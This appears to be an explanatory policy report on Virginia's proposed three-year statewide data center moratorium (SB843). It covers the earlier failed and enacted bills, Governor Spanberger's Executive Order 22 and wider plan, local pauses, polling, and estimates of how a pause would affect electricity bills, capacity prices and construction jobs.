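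Lawmakers could turn HB591 into a real planning law by naming an agency to write the plan, funding that agency and setting a deadline before the 2030 session. They could also pass it alongside SB843, since none of HB591's six aims requires the state to keep approving new data centers. The House passed HB591 in 2026, but on March 9 the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee voted 14–0 to continue it to the next session, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's page *HB591* (2026).

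## Why was a statewide moratorium proposed in 2026?

Perry proposed the moratorium after two sessions in which the General Assembly weakened, postponed or rejected most of the data center rules she and her allies wanted. She had been asking for ways to manage the industry's growth in January 2025, but by October 2026 she wanted to stop approvals for three years.

### The 2025 framework

On January 14, 2025, Perry and legislators from both parties presented a package of data center bills in Richmond. She said the industry "has largely grown unchecked" and called the package "a framework for responsible growth," according to WVTF's *Bipartisan legislators look to wrangle Virginia's data center growth* (2025).

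None of the bills she described would have paused construction. Perry's own bill, SB960, was meant to keep other ratepayers from paying for infrastructure that data centers need. Delegate Shelly Simonds wanted the industry to file environmental disclosure reports. Delegate Josh Thomas wanted broader site assessments before localities approved projects that use a lot of power. Delegate Rip Sullivan and Senator Creigh Deeds wanted to add efficiency standards to the industry's tax incentives.

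Few data center bills passed the General Assembly that session. Cardinal News counted about 20, four of which reached Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin. DLA Piper's *Recent legislative and local actions affecting data center development in Virginia* (2025) counted more than 40, three of which reached him.

SB960, which Perry sponsored with Republican senator Richard Stuart, originally required the SCC to determine that year whether other customers were unreasonably subsidizing data centers. If they were, the SCC would have to write rules to eliminate or minimize the subsidy. In the House, Delegate Irene Shin's HB2084 would have put data centers in their own customer class at Dominion and Appalachian Power, the main utility in the state's southwest.

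After rounds of amendments and negotiation between the two chambers in a conference committee, the bills were identical and no longer contained the words "data center." They directed the SCC to consider whether new customer classes would be reasonable, which Perry pointed out it could already do. She let SB960 die because she did not want her name on it, and Shin's version passed. Perry told Cardinal News, "We didn't do nearly enough."

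Youngkin then vetoed two of the bills that had passed. One was the site assessment bill from Thomas and Senator Adam Ebbin, which would have required developers to study noise at nearby homes and schools. The other, by Roem, would have ordered a study of programs for cutting electricity use when the grid is under strain. Youngkin had argued that localities, not the state, should control data centers, according to Cardinal News (2026).

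### The change of governor

Democrat Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, and her party had enlarged its majority in the House of Delegates. Spanberger promised in her inaugural speech to make "high energy users pay their fair share." But during her campaign she had told Cardinal News that she wanted a statewide strategy to help localities decide, "not a statewide mandate."

Legislators filed many more data center bills in 2026 than in 2025. MultiState (2026), a government relations firm, counted 61, of which 15 went to the governor.

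Warnings about the electricity supply had also become more serious. In January, WHRO (2026) reported that PJM's market monitor, the independent watchdog for the regional electricity market, had told PJM to stop connecting new data centers. WHRO also reported that rolling blackouts had become more likely, though not certain. People who oversee the grid were therefore already discussing a pause nine months before Perry released SB843.

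### Who should pay for transmission lines?

Perry returned to electricity costs in 2026 with SB339. Utilities have traditionally divided the cost of new power plants and transmission lines among customer groups by how much power each uses in the hour of highest demand. That hour used to depend on household heating and cooling in extreme weather, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Center Reform is at the Finish Line* (2026). Data centers use a lot of power all day and all year, so a formula based on the peak hour leaves out most of their consumption.

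Suppose data centers account for 40 percent of demand in the peak hour but 60 percent of electricity use over the year. A peak-hour formula would charge them 40 percent of the cost of a new line, while one that counted every hour equally would charge them 60 percent. Households and other businesses would pay the rest.

SB339 directed the SCC to re-examine how utilities divide transmission costs and to eliminate or minimize unreasonable subsidies for data centers. It also required Dominion to use a method called "probability of dispatch," which gives more weight to round-the-clock electricity use, in a rate proceeding before January 1, 2028. The Piedmont Environmental Council, which campaigned for the bill, warned that other ratepayers could otherwise have to pay $28 billion in transmission costs. JLARC, however, had found in 2024 that data centers were paying an appropriate share under existing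 rates, and the argument was mostly about what would happen as demand grew.

Seltzer reported that the Senate passed SB339 unanimously, but a House subcommittee recommended continuing it to 2027. The bill did not become law in 2026. The Virginia Conservation Network, a coalition of environmental groups, lists it as defeated, while MultiState expected lawmakers to take it up again.

The General Assembly did pass a different bill on costs, SB253, from Senator L. Louise Lucas. It would let the SCC charge data centers and other very large customers more of what Dominion pays for power at PJM's auctions, according to Royal Examiner's *Data Center Bills Dominated This Year's General Assembly. Here's What Passed* (2026). They could also be charged for financing the distribution lines and substations that mainly serve data centers. The House version, HB1393, sets the threshold at 25 MW, according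 to MultiState. Neither account mentions transmission costs, the subject of Perry's bill, so SB253 seems to have left them out.

### State certificates for large data centers

SB619 and HB155 would have made large data centers get a certificate from the SCC. A similar bill in 2025, HB2027, failed. It would have required certain facilities to show regulators that they would not raise electric bills or harm reliability, water supply or grid capacity, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Propose Data Center Energy Guardrails as Demand Soars* (2025).

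Thomas sponsored HB155, the 2026 House bill, which would have applied to new facilities that need more than 25 MW. The SCC would have considered whether a facility would raise other customers' bills or harm the environment and public health, and whether the grid had enough energy and capacity for it. The developer would also have had to secure energy storage, develop carbon-free generation or present a plan to reduce the facility's demand. Thomas complained in 2025 that there was "no adult in the room" when a locality approved a project without knowing where its power would come from. In 2026 he told Cardinal News that the SCC should be that adult.

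The 25 MW threshold covers most manufacturers as well as most data centers, according to the Royal Examiner (2026). By February 20, SB619, Senator Kannan Srinivasan's version, had a threshold of 90 MW, which the Piedmont Environmental Council said would still capture most grid connections for hyperscale data centers. Under SB619, the SCC could approve a certificate only if it found that the facility would not raise other customers' rates. It would also have to assess the combined environmental effects of growing demand, including those of new power plants, lines and substations, a step missing from Virginia's current process.

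The Senate passed SB619 by 23–16, with some Republican support. A House subcommittee then recommended laying it on the table, which normally kills a bill. HB155 never got out of its House committee. The Virginia Conservation Network lists both bills as defeated.

A certificate requirement could have slowed construction almost as much as a moratorium if the SCC had found that the grid was full, but a developer who brought enough new power and paid for it could still have built. Under SB843, that developer could still have to wait until 2030. After SB619 stalled, Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council told Seltzer that the bills still moving did not address the core problem, which was that Virginia was approving data centers too fast and without oversight.

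### How SB94 became a site assessment law

Roem's SB94 began as a bill to confine new data centers to industrial land. JLARC had recommended leaving such decisions to localities, but Roem said that localities had been slow to pass ordinances since its report. She also said that data centers and the energy infrastructure they need were making land in her district much more expensive, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily (2026). Her county, Prince William, was in court over a rezoning of farmland near Manassas National Battlefield for the Digital Gateway project.

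Thomas's HB153 required the same site assessments but did not restrict data centers to industrial zones. The House passed it by 90–7. The Senate passed SB94 more narrowly, by 21–18, on February 12. On February 25 the House replaced Roem's text with a version that left out the industrial zoning rule and approved it by 80–14. The Senate rejected the House version by 39–0 two days later, according to vote records compiled by PRIA, a bill tracker.

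The bill then went to a conference committee of three senators and three delegates. One of the senators, Republican Bill Stanley, had voted against SB94 and told Cardinal News that he did not support the zoning clause. The committee dropped the clause. On March 14, the House approved the compromise 91–4 and the Senate approved it 29–10.

Spanberger signed HB153 on April 13, according to BillTrack50's *HB153* (2026), and also signed the identical SB94. The law took effect on July 1 and requires noise studies for facilities of 100 MW or more. It exempts expansions of less than 100 MW at sites that already have approval. Under the Code of Virginia, the law does not limit local zoning authority, so a county can still approve a data center on farmland after reviewing a noise study.

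This was close to the bill that the General Assembly passed and Youngkin vetoed a year earlier. Roem told the Senate that "we should strengthen this" and called the final version "the bare minimum," the Royal Examiner reported. She later joined Perry on SB843.

Some other bills Spanberger signed did more. HB507 requires DEQ to deny air permits for new data center generators unless they are Tier 4 models or equally clean. Tier 4 generators pollute less than the Tier 2 models now in common use. HB892, another bill by Shin, orders an investigation of utilities' demand projections so that customers do not pay for unneeded infrastructure. HB284 and SB371 create programs that encourage large customers to reduce or shift their electricity use, but joining is voluntary.

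These laws make data centers somewhat cleaner and easier to plan for. None lets a state body refuse a data center on the grounds that Virginia lacks the electricity to run it.

### HB1515, the first moratorium bill

Shin introduced HB1515 on January 23, 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) consists of a definition of a data center and one sentence forbidding localities to give final approval to new ones. The ban would end once utilities had fulfilled "all pending requests" from data centers for grid connections, or on July 1, 2028, whichever came first.

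The ban would have started on July 1, 2026, and probably would have lasted the full two years allowed. Data centers had final contracts with Dominion for about 10 GW, and connecting even that much by mid-2028 would have been very difficult. The bill also did not specify whether requests that arrived during the ban would count as pending. If they did, the queue might never have emptied.

Supporters argued that the pause would help developers who already had their approvals. According to the Virginia Conservation Network's *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026), many finished data centers in Northern Virginia were waiting for power, and most projects in the final contract stage probably already had local approval. If localities stopped adding to the queue, the developers of those projects could count on getting electricity first. The pause would also discourage speculators from buying land for data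 centers that might not get power for years. The coalition said the bill "will not stop data center development."

It would be harder to promise that about SB843, which would also block the state permits that developers with local approval may still need.

The House Rules Committee assigned HB1515 to its Studies Subcommittee. On February 2 the subcommittee recommended continuing the bill to 2027, and the full committee agreed on February 6. Both were voice votes, according to VPAP's *HB1515* (2026), so there is no record of which delegates voted to postpone it.

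A committee may continue a bill because it needs more work or would cost too much. Political scientist Bob Holsworth said in Royal Examiner's *Uptick in Continued Virginia General Assembly Legislation Reflects Varied Motivations* (2026) that a committee may also continue a bill to kill it without offending its patron. Lawmakers continued 433 of the 2,366 bills they introduced in 2026, up from 370 in 2024. Holsworth attributed the large number of continued data center bills to a lack of consensus about what to do.

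Bill trackers disagree about what happened to HB1515 next:

| Source | Status or last action |
|---|---|
| VPAP | In the House; continued on February 6 |
| BillTrack50 (2026) | Dead on March 14, though its last listed action is the February 6 continuation |
| Virginia Conservation Network | Defeated |
| FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026) | "Continued from last session" on July 21 |

The session adjourned on March 14, so BillTrack50 may simply treat every bill that had not passed by then as dead. The July entry is probably routine too, because the agenda in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Rules* (2026) has the same entry for other bills the subcommittee continued on February 2, including one for year-round daylight saving time.

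House clerk Paul Nardo said that continued bills without action by November 16, 2026 would die before the 2027 session. He expected most of them to die, since the House Appropriations Committee is typically the only one that meets between sessions. HB1515 was in the Rules Committee, so it has probably died, and Shin would have to introduce a new bill to revive the proposal.

The same deadline applied to SB339 and HB591, the data center policy bill. Unless their committees acted in time, both would also have to start again in 2027. SB843 is a new bill, so the deadline did not affect it.

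### Pauses by localities

While the state bills stalled, several localities tried to slow development. Chesapeake voted to delay its review of data center applications for eight months. Suffolk paused new applications while it revised its rules, and the town of Front Royal began drafting a policy to ban data centers from all its zoning districts, according to Royal Examiner's *Loudoun County, Other Virginia Localities Consider Hitting the Brakes*.

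The proposed pause in Loudoun was the most striking because the county has gained so much from the industry. Supervisor Juli Briskman asked the board to have staff draft a plan for pausing new applications while the county reviewed its rules on noise, substations, on-site power and energy storage. She said residents had "basically been begging us to do something." Briskman acknowledged that data center taxes had helped fully fund schools and build a crisis center, but said the county now relied on them too much. The board was due to take up her motion on September 15, four weeks before Perry, whose district is based in the county, released SB843.

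It is unclear whether localities have the legal power to pause data center approvals. Even if they do, a developer blocked in Chesapeake can apply in another county. The new data center would still add demand to the same regional grid, so residents of a county that has stopped approving data centers may still get a transmission line that serves data centers elsewhere. A statewide moratorium would stop developers from avoiding a pause by applying elsewhere in Virginia, though they could still go to other states in PJM's region.

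Some campaigners saw the local pauses as a step toward a statewide one. Michelle Ueltschi of the Chesapeake Climate Action Fund said Chesapeake's vote could be a model for other localities and for state lawmakers.

### Perry's change of approach

When Perry released SB843 on October 13, 2026, her complaint was nearly the same as in January 2025. "This billion-dollar industry has grown unchecked and without guardrails for years," she said, according to Potomac Local News. But she now proposed a moratorium rather than guardrails alone. The failure of SB960 and SB339 probably helps explain the change, though her reported statement mentions neither bill.

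A moratorium would also give developers a reason to help lawmakers agree on permanent rules, especially if those rules let construction resume early. In 2025 and 2026, developers benefited from delay because they could keep getting approvals whenever a committee killed or postponed a bill. The incentive to help would weaken as July 2030 approached, because the ban would expire anyway.

Other lawmakers had lost patience too, like Perry. By mid-October, legislators had filed several moratorium bills, and some thought the governor's proposed plan for data centers did not go far enough, according to Virginia Mercury's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026).

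### Rallies and polls

On October 24, eleven days after Perry released the bill, hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium. They were worried about rising energy costs and environmental damage (Nwoko, 2026, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*). Residents had raised similar concerns in written comments to the Virginia House of Delegates while it was considering HB1515. Several from Goochland County, west of Richmond, asked delegates to keep data centers out of their area. One listed concerns about noise, water, electricity and older residents' home values.

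People who attend rallies or write to legislators usually care more about an issue than most voters do, so polls are a better guide to general opinion. Christopher Newport University, a public university in Virginia, released one in January 2026. Cardinal News reported these results:

| Proposed legal requirement | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise studies for data centers close to homes or schools | 81% |
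| No data centers within a mile of a national park, state park or historic site | 69% |
| Site assessments covering water, the grid, carbon emissions and agriculture | 63% |
| Renewable or nuclear energy for newly built data centers | 63% |

The poll's margin of error was 4.4 percentage points, which implies a sample of at least about 500 people. The table's descriptions are paraphrases, and the poll's exact wording could have affected the answers. Even so, support for every proposal was well above half.

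The General Assembly enacted the most popular of these rules, the noise study, for facilities of 100 MW or more. It did not pass the one-mile buffer or the clean energy requirement, and it left the broader site assessment to each locality. Most Virginians wanted more regulation on these questions than the 2026 session produced.

However, none of the reported poll questions were about a moratorium. Someone who wants a noise study may still want the data center built afterward, so the poll is weak evidence of support for SB843.

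## What other measures will compete with SB843 in 2027?

SB843's main competitor is Governor Spanberger's plan to regulate data centers without pausing them. She announced it on September 18, 2026. One part, Executive Order 22, took effect that day, but the General Assembly would have to pass the rest. Perry released her bill 25 days after the announcement. Other lawmakers have also filed moratorium bills.

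### What the executive order already does

Spanberger said the industry "won't have carte blanche to play by their own rules" (Krishnan, 2026, *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia's Data Center Boom*). Her order is more modest than that sounds, because a governor can direct the agencies she supervises but can't change state law or take over a county's zoning decisions.

The order bans state bodies under her supervision from signing or requiring new nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) that would hide important facts about a proposed commercial data center. Those facts include public incentives, expected resource demand and community effects, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger's EO 22 Rewrites Virginia's Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). John Fishwick, a former U.S. attorney, called the ban significant but noted that it does not bind local governments, which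 often negotiate directly with developers. A resident might therefore learn from a state agency how much water a project would use while the county keeps the same figure secret. NDAs that agencies signed before September 18 presumably remain in force.

The order also restricts state help for new data centers with an expected peak demand of at least 25 MW. They lose access to the Virginia Business Ready Sites Program, which helps prepare land for new employers, and to expedited permitting and similar discretionary programs. A developer with its own site and money can still apply for rezoning and DEQ permits.

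Accounts differ on whether these limits are already in force. Krishnan lists ending the site subsidies and the fast-track permits among Spanberger's proposals, while All Virginia News and Obando (2026), in *Virginia's new data center rules raise questions for construction*, attribute the limits to the order itself. Both may be right, since the governor can stop agencies from offering discretionary help now, and a law would stop her successors from restoring it. Governors do undo their predecessors' executive orders, and Spanberger's own order rescinded an order and a directive from Youngkin. Her term ends in January 2030, about six months before SB843's moratorium would end.

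Most of the order directs agencies to do work that will affect developers only once it produces rules. Agencies must speed up state noise regulations for data centers and review the combined effects of backup generators, including their number, fuel, running time and proximity to one another. DEQ's permits limit emissions one site at a time, so this review could reveal a problem in a place like Loudoun that no single application shows.

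Virginia Energy, the state's energy department, must develop criteria for identifying areas where cooling water is scarce. The order already designates the Eastern Virginia Groundwater Management Area as one. Agencies must also explore reusing waste heat and cooling with reclaimed water.

Spanberger created the cabinet-level post of chief energy officer, according to the Virginia Governor's Office. The officer has 120 days to produce a toolkit for localities, which makes it due on January 16, 2027, three days after the session opens. The toolkit will suggest questions for developers about electricity, water, noise, traffic, public services and community benefit agreements. It should help small counties whose staff have never reviewed a data center, though no reported part of the order requires them to use it.

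The same officer must work with utilities, the SCC and PJM to shield households from the cost of infrastructure built for data centers. The order could do little more than require this cooperation, because the governor does not supervise the SCC or PJM.

Meanwhile, localities and agencies can keep approving data centers. The Southwest Virginia Data Center Transparency Alliance, a citizens' group, welcomed the order but objected that it would not stop projects already under way, including a proposed Google campus in Botetourt County. The group asked for a special session and a moratorium, All Virginia News reported. SB843 might not stop that campus either if Google gets its approvals before July 2027.

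### What needs new laws

The proposal closest to SB843 would end by-right approval statewide for data centers that use more than 25 MW. Developers would need the local government's approval, as they already do in Loudoun. The rule would affect projects like the by-right data center near Ashland. Schmidt and Heckt reported that Democratic leaders have included it in their plans for the 2027 session.

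Under the rule, a county could still approve as many data centers as it wanted. It could also refuse one large project after another, and keep doing so after 2030. The rule would strengthen local control without limiting how much demand the state as a whole adds to the grid.

If the threshold covers only individual buildings that use more than 25 MW, a developer could avoid it by splitting a 150 MW campus into six buildings of 25 MW each. The General Assembly could prevent this by counting all the buildings on a site together.

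Spanberger also wants to ban NDAs between localities and data center developers, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026). A ban would close the largest gap in her order and would matter most in rural counties where residents hear about a project only after officials have discussed it for months.

The governor's cost proposals would require utilities to allocate a fairer share of transmission and generation costs to data centers and other large customers. Perry's SB339 also dealt with transmission costs, so she could reasonably support this part of the plan even if the governor opposes the moratorium.

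The plan would also require developers to make larger financial commitments at the start of a project, to discourage speculation. Dominion's $250,000 deposit for an engineering study is small compared with the cost of a large data center. A larger deposit would probably remove some of the weaker projects from the queue and give planners a better idea of how much demand to expect.

The environmental proposals include standards for energy efficiency, water use and land use, as well as limits on generating power from natural gas on site. Those limits could rule out arrangements like Vantage's gas turbines in Sterling, depending on how lawmakers write them. Spanberger would offer incentives for solar and wind backup power instead. Neither source is available on demand, so a data center relying on them in an outage would also need batteries.

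Supporters called the plan the "most comprehensive and aggressive" effort of its kind in the country, Krishnan reported. Critics pointed out that it has no moratorium, no cap on the electricity demand of new data centers and no change to the industry's tax exemptions. If the main worry is the grid, the missing cap is the most serious omission, because developers could meet every new standard, win their local votes and still add demand faster than utilities can build power plants. SB843 does not cap demand either, but for three years it would stop most new projects from adding to it.

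Spanberger said her standards would apply mainly to future projects, though she expects existing data centers to comply over time. Her plan could therefore impose noise or generator rules on existing facilities, which SB843 mostly doesn't affect.

### Why did Spanberger stop short of a moratorium?

Spanberger told Politico in July 2026 that the data center industry is important to Virginia's economy, national security and the country's technological leadership. She described banning data centers as "walking away from the table," according to the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger draws a hard line on data center bans* (2026).

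Days earlier, she had approved a state budget containing Virginia's first tax on the electricity data centers use. The Governor's Office called it the first of its kind. She told Politico that the budget made data centers "pay their fair share" while preserving the industry.

"Walking away from the table" suggests that a moratorium would weaken the state's bargaining position. While companies want approvals, the state can ask for cleaner generators or higher payments in return. It would have less to offer if it refused all new data centers until 2030. This argument is reasonable for companies that could build elsewhere, but weaker for those already in Virginia, which would still care about their tax exemptions and electricity rates. A credible threat of a moratorium might also make the industry more willing to accept new rules.

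She gave that interview three months before Perry released SB843, so she was not responding to its three-year pause, which would be a much smaller step than a permanent ban.

Governor Spanberger and Perry describe the problem in similar terms. In September, Spanberger said the industry had expanded "without a coordinated or clear plan" for its effects on electric bills, water, land and air. They disagree about whether localities and agencies should keep approving data centers while the state develops a plan. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that several environmental groups and residents had asked for a pause during that time, but Spanberger did not include one.

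Her approach to the industry's tax breaks has been similar. The executive order followed a months-long budget fight over the tax breaks, according to *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers 'accountable'* (Beyer, 2026). In June, she backed a House Democratic proposal to evaluate the industry's impact and reassess the state's incentives, calling it "a clear roadmap." A strongly opinionated Augusta Free Press article called the proposal a "do-nothing approach" meant to preserve $1.9 billion a year in tax breaks. The electricity tax shows that she was willing to do more than study the industry, but she has consistently preferred to change the terms on which it grows.

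### The other moratorium bills

Virginia Mercury reported that by mid-October, lawmakers had filed a set of bills to pause all data center development in Virginia. SB843 is one of them. The other bills' patrons, pause lengths and end conditions are unconfirmed.

Committees often combine bills on the same subject. In 2026, for example, lawmakers incorporated another data center bill into Roem's SB94, according to the Virginia Conservation Network. If a committee combined the moratorium bills, SB843 could keep its number but have the moratorium length or exemptions from a different bill.

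The length of a moratorium would determine how much time lawmakers have to agree on permanent rules. Under SB843, they could use the regular sessions of 2028, 2029 and 2030. A one-year moratorium starting on the same date would leave them only the 2028 session. But it would do less harm to developers whose projects are nearly ready, so it might be easier to pass.

A moratorium could also end when the state meets a condition, as HB1515's could have. This would tie the pause to the problem it is meant to solve, but people could argue for years about whether the state had met the condition. A sensible compromise would end the moratorium when the new rules take effect, or in July 2030 at the latest.

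Lawmakers could instead give localities explicit power to pause approvals. Whether any of the October bills does this is unconfirmed. Such a law would remove the legal doubt over pauses like Chesapeake's, and it would fit Spanberger's campaign promise to help localities decide rather than impose a statewide mandate. Developers could still move to a county that has not paused approvals.

### Which measures could pass together?

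| Measure | Who is restrained | From when | For how long | Size threshold | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB843 | Localities and state agencies; possibly utilities | July 1, 2027 | Three years | None reported | Earlier approvals probably stand; the ban blocks any that are still missing |
| Executive Order 22 | State bodies under the governor | September 18, 2026 | Until a governor rescinds it | 25 MW or more for limits on state help; none reported for the NDA ban | Existing approvals stand |
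| Governor's proposal to end by-right approval | Developers, who would need local approval | Depends on the bill | No end date reported | More than 25 MW | Mainly affects future projects |
| Governor's other proposals | Localities (NDAs), utilities (costs) and developers (environmental standards and financial commitments) | Depends on the bills | No end date reported | Varies; the cost rules are for large customers | Mainly affect future projects; existing data centers would comply over time |
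| Other moratorium bills | Data center developers statewide | Unconfirmed | Temporary; lengths unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The measures would treat a 150 MW project on land already zoned for data centers differently. If the developer submits a site plan in August 2027 that meets every requirement, local staff must approve it under current law. The governor's proposal would require a local vote first, while SB843 would delay the project until July 2030. The governor's by-right rule would not apply to a 20 MW project on the same land, but SB843 probably would.

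The General Assembly could pass both SB843 and the governor's by-right rule. The rule would have little effect during the moratorium, because localities could not approve new data centers. After the moratorium, developers would need a vote for large projects that they could once have built by right. This would partly fix a weakness in SB843, which, as reported, does not require the state to have any new rules ready by 2030.

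A ban on local NDAs would also be useful during a moratorium. Developers would still be buying land and talking to county officials to prepare for 2030, and residents would have three years to find out what the developers were planning.

The proposals on costs and clean power are harder to combine with SB843. Its ban on state approvals might block the new rates that Spanberger wants data centers to pay and the permits for cleaner generators at existing sites. Lawmakers could avoid both conflicts by exempting rate cases and pollution controls from the moratorium.

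Two moratorium bills would conflict if they set different end dates or treated unfinished projects differently. Suppose SB843 ran until 2030 and covered projects under construction, while another bill expired in 2028 and exempted them. A developer with a half-finished building would not know which law applied unless the General Assembly specified this in the text.

Spanberger's plan also gives legislators a political alternative to SB843. Those nervous about a moratorium can vote for the 25 MW rule and the cost proposals and tell constituents that the state has acted, without sending the governor a bill she might veto. Perry's supporters will have to persuade them that the state should stop approvals for three years even if the rules improve.

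## Would a three-year pause help or harm Virginians?

A three-year pause would probably prevent or delay part of a future rise in electricity bills, but it would not lower Virginians' current bills. It would also reduce construction work in the state and slow the growth of local tax revenue. The size of these effects depends on how many projects receive approval before July 2027 and on where developers move the rest.

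Perry's case for the bill starts with the cost of power. She said that "families face rising electric bills" while the industry grows, according to Potomac Local News. When Roem proposed confining data centers to industrial land earlier in 2026, she argued that the industry was making land in her district more expensive.

In *A Renewed Call to Pass Data Center Reform Legislation*, a letter to supporters from the 2026 session, the Piedmont Environmental Council regretted that lawmakers had set aside HB1515, the earlier and shorter pause. It blamed localities for approving huge campuses "without any state review" of the effects on the grid, ratepayers and the environment.

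The industry's main reply to SB843 comes from Nicole Riley of its trade group, the Data Center Coalition. She told Heckt that "a top-down, statewide moratorium is the wrong approach" and that states that seem closed to investment could lose jobs and tax revenue to their neighbors. She said many local governments, economic developers, business leaders and labor unions agreed, but she did not name any.

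The Virginia Chamber of Commerce objected even to Governor Spanberger's milder plan. Its president, Brad Hall, argued in September that new requirements should not put Virginia at a competitive disadvantage, according to Falls Church News-Press' *Virginia Chamber Raises Concerns Over Spanberger Data Center Framework* (2026). He spoke before Perry released SB843, but the Chamber would presumably object more strongly to a ban on approvals.

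### How do data centers raise other people's bills?

When a utility builds a power plant, the SCC normally lets it recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over several decades. If the utility builds the plant because of data centers but they pay only part of the cost, its other customers pay the rest. Transmission lines work the same way, which is why Perry's SB339 focused on the formula for dividing their cost.

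New demand can also raise the price of electricity itself. Power companies run their cheapest plants first and turn to more expensive ones as demand rises. If Virginia's plants can't meet demand, utilities must import more power from the regional market, where prices sometimes spike.

PJM's capacity market adds another cost. PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year, whether or not they run much. It forecasts the region's peak demand, adds a reserve, and holds an auction. The most expensive offer it needs to accept generally sets the price for all accepted offers. A higher forecast can therefore raise payments to decades-old plants as well as new ones.

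For the year that began in June 2024, the auction price was about $29 per megawatt per day. The next year it was about $270 in most of the region and about $444 in Dominion's territory. For the year that began in June 2026 it was about $329, the maximum under PJM's temporary price cap. Prices rose partly because of data centers, but also because old plants had closed and PJM had become stricter about how much each remaining plant could count toward the reserve.

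Dominion's customers don't pay the whole increase, because Dominion owns power plants that earn the same higher price. Customers of a utility that buys most of its capacity have less protection.

### What JLARC estimated in 2024

JLARC hired consultants to forecast demand, model the power plants and lines needed to meet it, and check whether each group of customers was paying for the costs it caused. They found that data centers paid an appropriate share. This contradicts the common claim that households were already subsidizing the industry in 2024, at least in how utilities divided their costs among customers.

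JLARC estimated that by 2040 a typical Dominion household could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month for generation and transmission, or $168 to $444 a year. These figures are in constant dollars, so they don't include inflation.

Perry cited the upper figure, $37, when she argued for SB960 in 2025, according to Royal Examiner. She said bills "could" rise by that much, which is fair, but the figure is the top of a range for 2040, not a measurement of what data centers have added to bills so far.

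JLARC also warned that the remaining customers would have to pay for power plants and lines built for data centers that never came or later closed. The risk is more sudden for electric cooperatives, which could go bankrupt if a data center failed to pay a large enough power bill.

The SCC has since dealt with part of the problem. In November 2025 it created GS5, the separate rate class for Dominion customers that need at least 25 MW. Starting in January 2027, these customers must sign 14-year contracts. They must pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and 60 percent of the generation capacity, even if they use less. A developer that reserves 150 MW and uses only 50 MW would still have to pay for much of the capacity it doesn't use.

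GS5 protects other customers mainly from data centers that use less power than they promised. It offers less protection from data centers that use the full amount, because their demand can still raise energy and capacity prices for everyone. Nate Benforado of the Southern Environmental Law Center, which takes part in these rate cases, told Heckt that reform at the SCC "is slow and it is incomplete."

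This is a good argument for some limit on growth. Better rate design can change who pays for a new power plant, but it can't make electricity plentiful. JLARC suggested a separate customer class for data centers, a different division of costs and more frequent rate changes to "help insulate" other customers, but did not promise that these measures would protect those customers completely.

### How much could the pause save?

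JLARC's estimate of $14 to $37 covers all the growth in demand it expected by 2040. SB843 would affect only part of that growth, and would delay much of it rather than prevent it.

By a rough calculation, the moratorium would save the household about $3 to $7 a month in 2040, or three-sixteenths of the extra cost JLARC estimated. This assumes that the extra cost builds up evenly over the 16 years from 2024 to 2040, that the moratorium stops all growth for three years, and that growth then resumes at its old pace without catching up.

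The second assumption overstates the saving in 2040 because operating data centers could keep adding servers under their existing contracts. The third also overstates it, since developers could spend the three years preparing and then build faster than before.

The saving could be larger in some years before then. Capacity prices climb steeply when supply is tight, so they can fall a lot if demand drops modestly. But PJM has already held the auctions that set prices through May 2028, so a moratorium starting in July 2027 could not change those prices. It would affect later prices only if PJM lowered its forecast.

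A pause would also give utilities more time to build. JLARC's consultants estimated that meeting half of the expected demand, if the state ignored its climate law, would take a new 1,500 MW gas plant every two years for 15 years. Virginia has built gas plants that quickly only in its busiest recent period, from 2012 to 2018. At that rate, a complete three-year stop in growth would postpone the need for about 2,250 MW of gas plants. Building more slowly might also make the plants cheaper, because utilities would face less competition for turbines and skilled workers.

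### Why bills would not fall

Suppose a utility serves one million households and several data centers. In 2026 it finishes a transmission line that costs $120 million a year to finance and maintain for the next 30 years. Households pay 40 percent of this and data centers pay the rest, so each household pays $4 a month.

Without a moratorium, new data centers would require a second line in 2029, at the same cost, divided the same way. With the moratorium, the utility would not need that line until 2032, and nothing else would change.

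| Year | Household's monthly cost without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4 | $4 |
| 2029 | $8 | $4 |
| 2032 | $8 | $8 |

The pause saves each household $144 over three years. But the household still pays at least $4, because the utility has to pay for the first line even after data centers stop arriving.

The pause could even keep bills higher for a while if the first line had spare capacity. Suppose new data centers would have used that capacity in 2028 and taken on more of the line's cost, cutting households' share from 40 to 30 percent. If the moratorium kept those data centers away, each household would keep paying $4 a month for the line instead of $3.

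A new data center's effect on electric bills depends on whether it needs new infrastructure or helps pay for what already exists. A data center is more likely to need new infrastructure in Northern Virginia, where finished buildings are waiting for power. In a rural county with an underused substation, it could instead help pay for existing infrastructure, but SB843 would stop approvals in both places.

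### Jobs and construction

The Virginia Chamber credits the industry with 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion in economic output. These are the same figures JLARC published in 2024, so they aren't independent evidence. JLARC also found that most of the benefit comes from building data centers rather than operating them.

Data centers employ far more people during construction than after they open. Data center companies told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and has about 1,500 workers on site at its peak. If the moratorium meant ten fewer buildings at peak construction at the same time, about 15,000 fewer construction workers would be on site. Those ten buildings would employ about 500 people once they opened.

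This is why construction unions have more at stake than most of the industry's permanent employees. Operating data centers would stay open under a ban on new approvals, but builders would eventually have fewer projects. Some workers could build power plants, factories or houses instead, so fewer people would lose work than the number of canceled jobs. Electricians who specialize in data centers might find it harder to match their pay locally.

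Construction would slow some time after July 1, 2027, because projects with all their approvals could still go ahead. A developer that got its last approval in June 2027 and started right away could be building until the end of 2028. Loudoun's pipeline at the end of 2024 was equivalent to almost 240 typical buildings, and the buildings that already have all their approvals could provide work for years. The slowdown would come sooner if many of the rest still lacked state permits in July 2027.

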